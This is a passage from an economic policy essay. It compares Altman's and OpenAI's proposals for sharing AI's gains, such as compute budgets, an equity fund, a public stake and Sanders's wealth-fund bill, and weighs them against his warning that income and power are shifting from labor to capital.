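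In that last scenario the AI software's share of income also falls to zero. Software can spread quickly to whatever hardware is available, so the number of chips and robots limits production. This is the most serious theoretical problem for the cheap-AI remedy, because the owners of hardware end up with all the income even when intelligence is as abundant as Altman wants. This year's combination of falling token prices and rising GPU rents looks like a small version of the same thing, though it may last only until chip factories catch up.

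The survey also covers "state-issued compute and robot permits". Governments would cap the total amount of compute and robots, sell tradable permits to build them, and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. This sounds like Altman's budget but is a different policy. Growiec and colleagues treat the scheme as equivalent to a tax on capital that funds a basic income. A small group would still own the machines, but evasion would be harder because companies would have to pay before they built anything.

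They don't assess a free allowance of AI use, but their analysis of a tax on tokens indicates how one would fare. Such a tax reduces inequality at first and then loses its effect, because software earns a shrinking part of national income. A fixed number of tokens would have the same problem, since it is a claim on that part. A permanent share of the world's compute would be a claim on the part of income that grows, and in this model it would work much like owning capital.

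They favor universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of capital or its income, and a basic income that governments fund by taxing capital and raise in line with it. In theory, both can spread income equally well. In practice, universal basic capital has an advantage because its payments grow automatically with the capital stock, whereas owners who pay a tax have reason to hide their capital, move it abroad, or lobby against increases in the basic income. But people must not be able to sell or accumulate their shares, or the effect on inequality collapses. The same restriction should apply to the right to all future tokens under a compute budget, because selling that right is like selling the share itself, and people short of money would be the most likely to do it. People could still sell this year's tokens without lasting harm, since that is like spending a dividend.

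The model is deliberately simple. It leaves out market power and consumers' tastes, so it can't account for Trammell's point that people may keep paying for human company and performance. It also shows where income shares end up but not how long they take to get there. A national scheme does little for countries that own few data centers, since much of the income from AI would go abroad. Altman's compute budget is meant for everyone on Earth, which is an advantage over a fund that pays only one country's citizens.

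### The case for access

Altman gave Von his best argument for cheap AI just before raising the token idea. If everyone had GPT-7 for free, he said, people might become so much more productive that wealth would grow faster and spread more widely than ever, and it wouldn't matter that they didn't own "the cluster", meaning the hardware. He voices the same hope in his 2025 essay, where he writes that a great deal of talent lacks the resources to express itself.

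He doesn't spell out the mechanism, but a good candidate is that AI could make it cheaper to start a company. Founders usually need money because they have to pay engineers, designers and lawyers before the first sale. This gives people with capital much of their leverage, since they choose which founders to back and can ask for a large stake in return. If AI does most of the early work for a few hundred dollars, many founders won't need them. Employees gain too, including those who never leave, because an employer has to treat people better when they could plausibly set up on their own. Of all the arguments for either remedy, this one bears most directly on the balance of *power*, as opposed to the split of income.

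There is already some sign of it. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an October interview, Altman describes children of eight or ten making complete video games and says a full 3D game now takes ten minutes. But if a child can make a game in ten minutes, so can everyone else, and few people will pay for one. Founders make money from things their rivals can't easily copy, such as a license, a good location, customers' trust, or more compute than anyone else. Large companies can buy far more compute than a person with a free account gets, and that advantage grows over time if Altman's third observation is right.

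Altman acknowledges that access might not be enough. He told Von that AI's most important products might be new cures, energy sources and spaceships, and that most of the value might go to the owners of the cluster. In that case, he said, society would very quickly demand a new economic model that shares that value.

Which of Altman's two futures arrives depends largely on whether people stay necessary. As long as some essential task needs a human, a person with cheap AI has something scarce to sell, and better AI can make it more valuable. If AI can do every essential task, customers can get anything she offers directly from the machine, and she has to live on what she owns or what others agree to give her. Altman's "very quickly" is doubtful because workers would be asking for a share of the machines just when employers no longer needed them and a strike would do little harm. That is a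 good reason to spread ownership early, even for someone who expects access to AI to be enough for years.

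## How OpenAI's proposals and business compare with the warning

Altman's first proposal, in his 2021 essay, was to spread ownership through an American Equity Fund. Every year, companies above a certain valuation would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and private landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in dollars. The fund would pay every adult citizen yearly in cash and company shares. He preferred taking shares to taxing profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them offshore.

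Altman called the plan a conversation starter, but its terms were demanding. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and at that valuation the company would owe $21.3 billion in shares a year. If it paid by issuing new shares and nobody sold theirs, the public would own just under 5% of the company after two years and about half after 27 (1 − 0.975ⁿ after n years).

### From the tax plan to a 5% stake

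OpenAI published its proposals on April 6, 2026, in a 13-page paper. One is a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. According to The Decoder, the paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out where the money would come from. The paper also suggests shifting taxes from labor to capital. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, quotes options including higher taxes on "capital gains at the top", corporate income and lasting profits from AI, and perhaps "taxes related to automated labor". Other proposals include a four-day week at full pay and incentives for companies to keep and retrain workers.

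OpenAI's web page introducing its paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models to people who would develop the ideas further.

The paper's tax options would probably cost OpenAI less than Altman's 2021 plan. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, cites internal projections that the company will lose $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, including $14 billion this year. OpenAI would owe nothing under a tax on profits while it was losing money, whereas the 2021 plan's tax on shares would have taken $21.3 billion. Under the paper's options, OpenAI's investors would still pay more capital gains tax when they sold, and a tax on automated labor could put off its customers. But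 Altman's argument from 2021 counts against relying on profits.

Altman had also been privately pursuing public ownership. The news outlet NOTUS reported that he first pitched a government stake to Donald Trump in early 2025, according to The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*. Semafor also dates the offer to 2025 and reports that he imagined a cross between the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays Alaskans a dividend from oil money, and Trump Accounts, a federal scheme of investment accounts for children. The two remedies in *Three Observations*, published in February 2025, concern only access to AI, so they probably don't reflect all of his thinking that year.

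In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) bases the $42.6 billion figure on OpenAI's March valuation. Altman wanted other American AI companies to hand over similar stakes, but it was unclear whether they would. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the conversations as very preliminary and said a deal would likely need an act of Congress.

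On June 18, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make the largest AI companies give half of their stock, once, to a public fund, ten times the proposed 5% stake in OpenAI. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that paying out 5% of the fund a year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. At the same payout rate, the 5% stake in OpenAI would give each of about 340 million Americans roughly $6 a year. A 5% stake in every company covered by Sanders's bill would give each of them about $100 a year.

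| Proposal | What companies would give | What citizens would get | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund (Altman, 2021) | Shares worth 2.5% of market value every year | A yearly payment in cash and shares, funded partly by a land tax | An idea in an essay |
| Public wealth fund (OpenAI, April 2026) | Left open | Investment returns | An idea in a policy paper |
| Government stake in OpenAI (reported July 2026) | 5% of shares | About $6 a year at a 5% payout | No known transfer |
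| Sanders's bill (June 2026) | 50% of shares, once | Over $1,000 a year, and votes through a public commission | Not law |

Even the $6 depends on someone being willing to sell shares, because a company that is losing money can hardly pay dividends. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, the Sanders bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

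Altman's warning was about power, and the Sanders bill is the only one of these proposals that clearly gives the public some control over AI companies. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, could use the fund's votes to block company decisions. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, objects that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporations and government. This is a reasonable worry about the smaller stake too. When the Financial Times published its report, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, and a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial reason to approve a release.

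None of the four proposals would directly strengthen workers' position with their employers. A large enough income from shares would do so indirectly, because people who can live without a job for a while can refuse a bad one, but an extra $6 a year is too little to have that effect.

### What OpenAI sells and who owns it

OpenAI exists to build AGI, which its mission statement describes as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The economics blogger Noah Smith quotes this definition in Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot* and points out that the company now uses the term less. Its 2026 statement of principles mentions AGI twice, compared with 12 times in 2018. In *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that the agents OpenAI was starting to release would eventually feel like virtual co-workers. OpenAI is among the companies that would gain if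 employers bought these agents instead of hiring people.

The word "most" in the definition matters because, in the model by Growiec and colleagues, the labor share collapses only if AI can do every essential task. OpenAI could therefore achieve its goal and still eventually leave labor with a stable share, though possibly after a long period of rising inequality.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stated mission alongside its shareholders' returns. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control and held about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. These percentages shrank when new investors put in $122 billion in March 2026. According to the Chinese business site TMTPost, the $852 billion valuation includes that money, so the new investors got about 14% of the company.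 A 5% public stake would dilute the existing owners about a third as much as that round did, although the investors paid for their shares.

Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, expects the shift that Altman warned about. He thinks AI could automate 80% of current jobs by 2030, and told Fortune (2026) that the balance of income between labor and capital will tilt dramatically.

The foundation's holding is several times larger than the stake Altman offered the government, so one could argue that a good part of OpenAI already belongs to the public. But citizens receive no dividends from the foundation and don't elect its board, so what they get depends on how it spends its money. It has announced $250 million, about 0.03% of OpenAI's March valuation, for grants, partnerships and direct work to help workers through AI's disruptions. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of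 AI* does touch on power as well as income. It expresses interest in giving workers "agency over AI deployment" and citizens a voice in the institutions that shape economic change.

OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares on the stock market. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported, but has since postponed it. As of December 1, the company was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it had hoped. It had raised about $11 billion by December 2, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026).

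Even the reduced target would value OpenAI at nearly one and a half times its March figure. Anyone who held shares through those nine months would gain, but most people who live on wages had no way to buy any. A listing would let them buy shares, but only at the later price and only if they had savings to invest. The trouble with the fundraising also shows that owners of AI companies bear risks, and a public stake would lose value too if OpenAI's value fell.

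OpenAI's free products and price cuts fit Altman's remedy of making AI cheap, but they fit an ordinary growth strategy equally well, since free users may become paying ones. They are therefore weak evidence of how seriously the company takes his warning. Giving away shares would be better evidence because the owners would lose part of their stake.

### The change of message about jobs

In spring 2026 Altman said that the purpose of AI is not to take people's jobs, and he called the heads of AI companies "tone-deaf" for announcing that it will. At a conference hosted by the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, he said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level white-collar jobs AI would have eliminated by then; he had expected more. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Would Like the Record to Show AI Will Not Take* quotes the remark, along with his comment that he had seen a real risk and that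 it still might be one.

Altman was revising a forecast about how quickly one kind of job would disappear, not withdrawing his warning about the balance between labor and capital. The labor share can collapse even while everyone keeps a job and earns more, as happens in the simple model economy when capital easily replaces labor. To withdraw the warning, Altman would have to say something like pay will keep up with the income from machines, or workers will keep their leverage, and he said neither.

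Altman's actions before and after the conference also suggest that he hadn't dropped the concern. Angelo reports that in April he told Axios about a "senior Republican" who feared that "way too much leverage" would end up with capital. In July he was reportedly still discussing a public stake in OpenAI.

The revised forecast makes the warning somewhat less urgent. If companies still need junior staff, those workers have more bargaining power than Altman had feared. But the Stanford economists found a 19% employment gap among young workers in exposed jobs, so it's unclear how relieved he should be. His remark doesn't contradict their finding, since he said only that the losses were smaller than he had expected.

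### Motives

Noah Smith sees good business reasons for the new message. Polls show the American public turning strongly against AI, and politicians are openly discussing nationalization. An industry is more likely to get favorable terms from the government if people don't think it destroys jobs. OpenAI may also want to look like the human-friendly alternative to Anthropic, whose chief executive has been predicting huge job losses. Smith is still happy about the change, because he thinks that if AI researchers keep saying their technology will augment people, they may come to believe it and start building it that way.

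Gizmodo is harsher, suggesting that Altman's old predictions helped attract investors who wanted a machine that would eliminate their labor costs, and that he changed his message only once OpenAI was valued at nearly $1 trillion and heading for the stock market. It adds that OpenAI won't stop selling its technology to companies that will try to replace people with it.

Gizmodo's theory is hard to test because it would fit almost anything Altman said. He could make gloomy forecasts to impress investors or cheerful ones to calm voters. What he said when his incentives were different is more useful evidence. He wrote in 2021 that "we will discover new jobs", and Noahpinion quotes similar statements from 2024 and 2025, so his belief in new kinds of work predates the pivot by at least five years. His 2023 statement that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop" is consistent with that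 belief, since old jobs can disappear while new ones appear. In 2026 he mainly changed his timing and his emphasis, and the change in emphasis may well owe something to public relations.

The April paper drew the same suspicion. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, notes that it appeared while the company faced growing competition and the pressures of an upcoming listing. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* agrees that readers should be wary of self-interest, but calls the paper more visionary and comprehensive than anything public institutions have produced so far. Both can be right, since a proposal to tax capital gains can be a good idea even if a company published it to improve its image.

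In *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, Ben Werdmuller argues against the 5% stake. He says that dividends from 5% of the sector can't replace wages at scale, and that a government with money in AI might be lenient with the industry. He concedes that leniency isn't certain, since Britain has promoted electric cars despite its tax revenue from fossil fuels. He also finds it perverse to make people who have lost their jobs dependent on the success of the companies responsible.

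Werdmuller is right about the size of the stake, as the $6 figure shows, but the dependence he calls perverse is also what would make a larger stake useful. If AI companies flourish by taking over people's work, wages suffer and the companies' shares rise, so owning shares would partly insure workers against the loss. The insurance could fail if competition pushed the gains from AI software to chip makers or to the businesses that use it, because OpenAI's shares might then do badly just as workers were losing out. The fund in the April paper would be less vulnerable to this than a stake in OpenAI alone, because it would also invest in the wider economy. That would also reduce its exposure to the tech industry's booms and busts, which is Futurism's objection to the fund.

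Another complaint is that OpenAI asks others to repair damage from which it profits. One company can't set tax policy, so it would be odd to blame OpenAI for leaving that to governments. It has also suggested taxes that would hit its own investors and any profits it eventually makes. But OpenAI doesn't need a tax law to give away shares. Its owners could put 5% into an independent trust for the public, much as they left a far larger holding with a nonprofit in 2025. They wouldn't have to wait for their rivals, since issuing shares to a trust uses no cash and doesn't raise the cost of running a model. Doing so might put off some investors when the company is struggling to fill a funding round, which is a real drawback, but OpenAI would need only its owners' permission to accept it.
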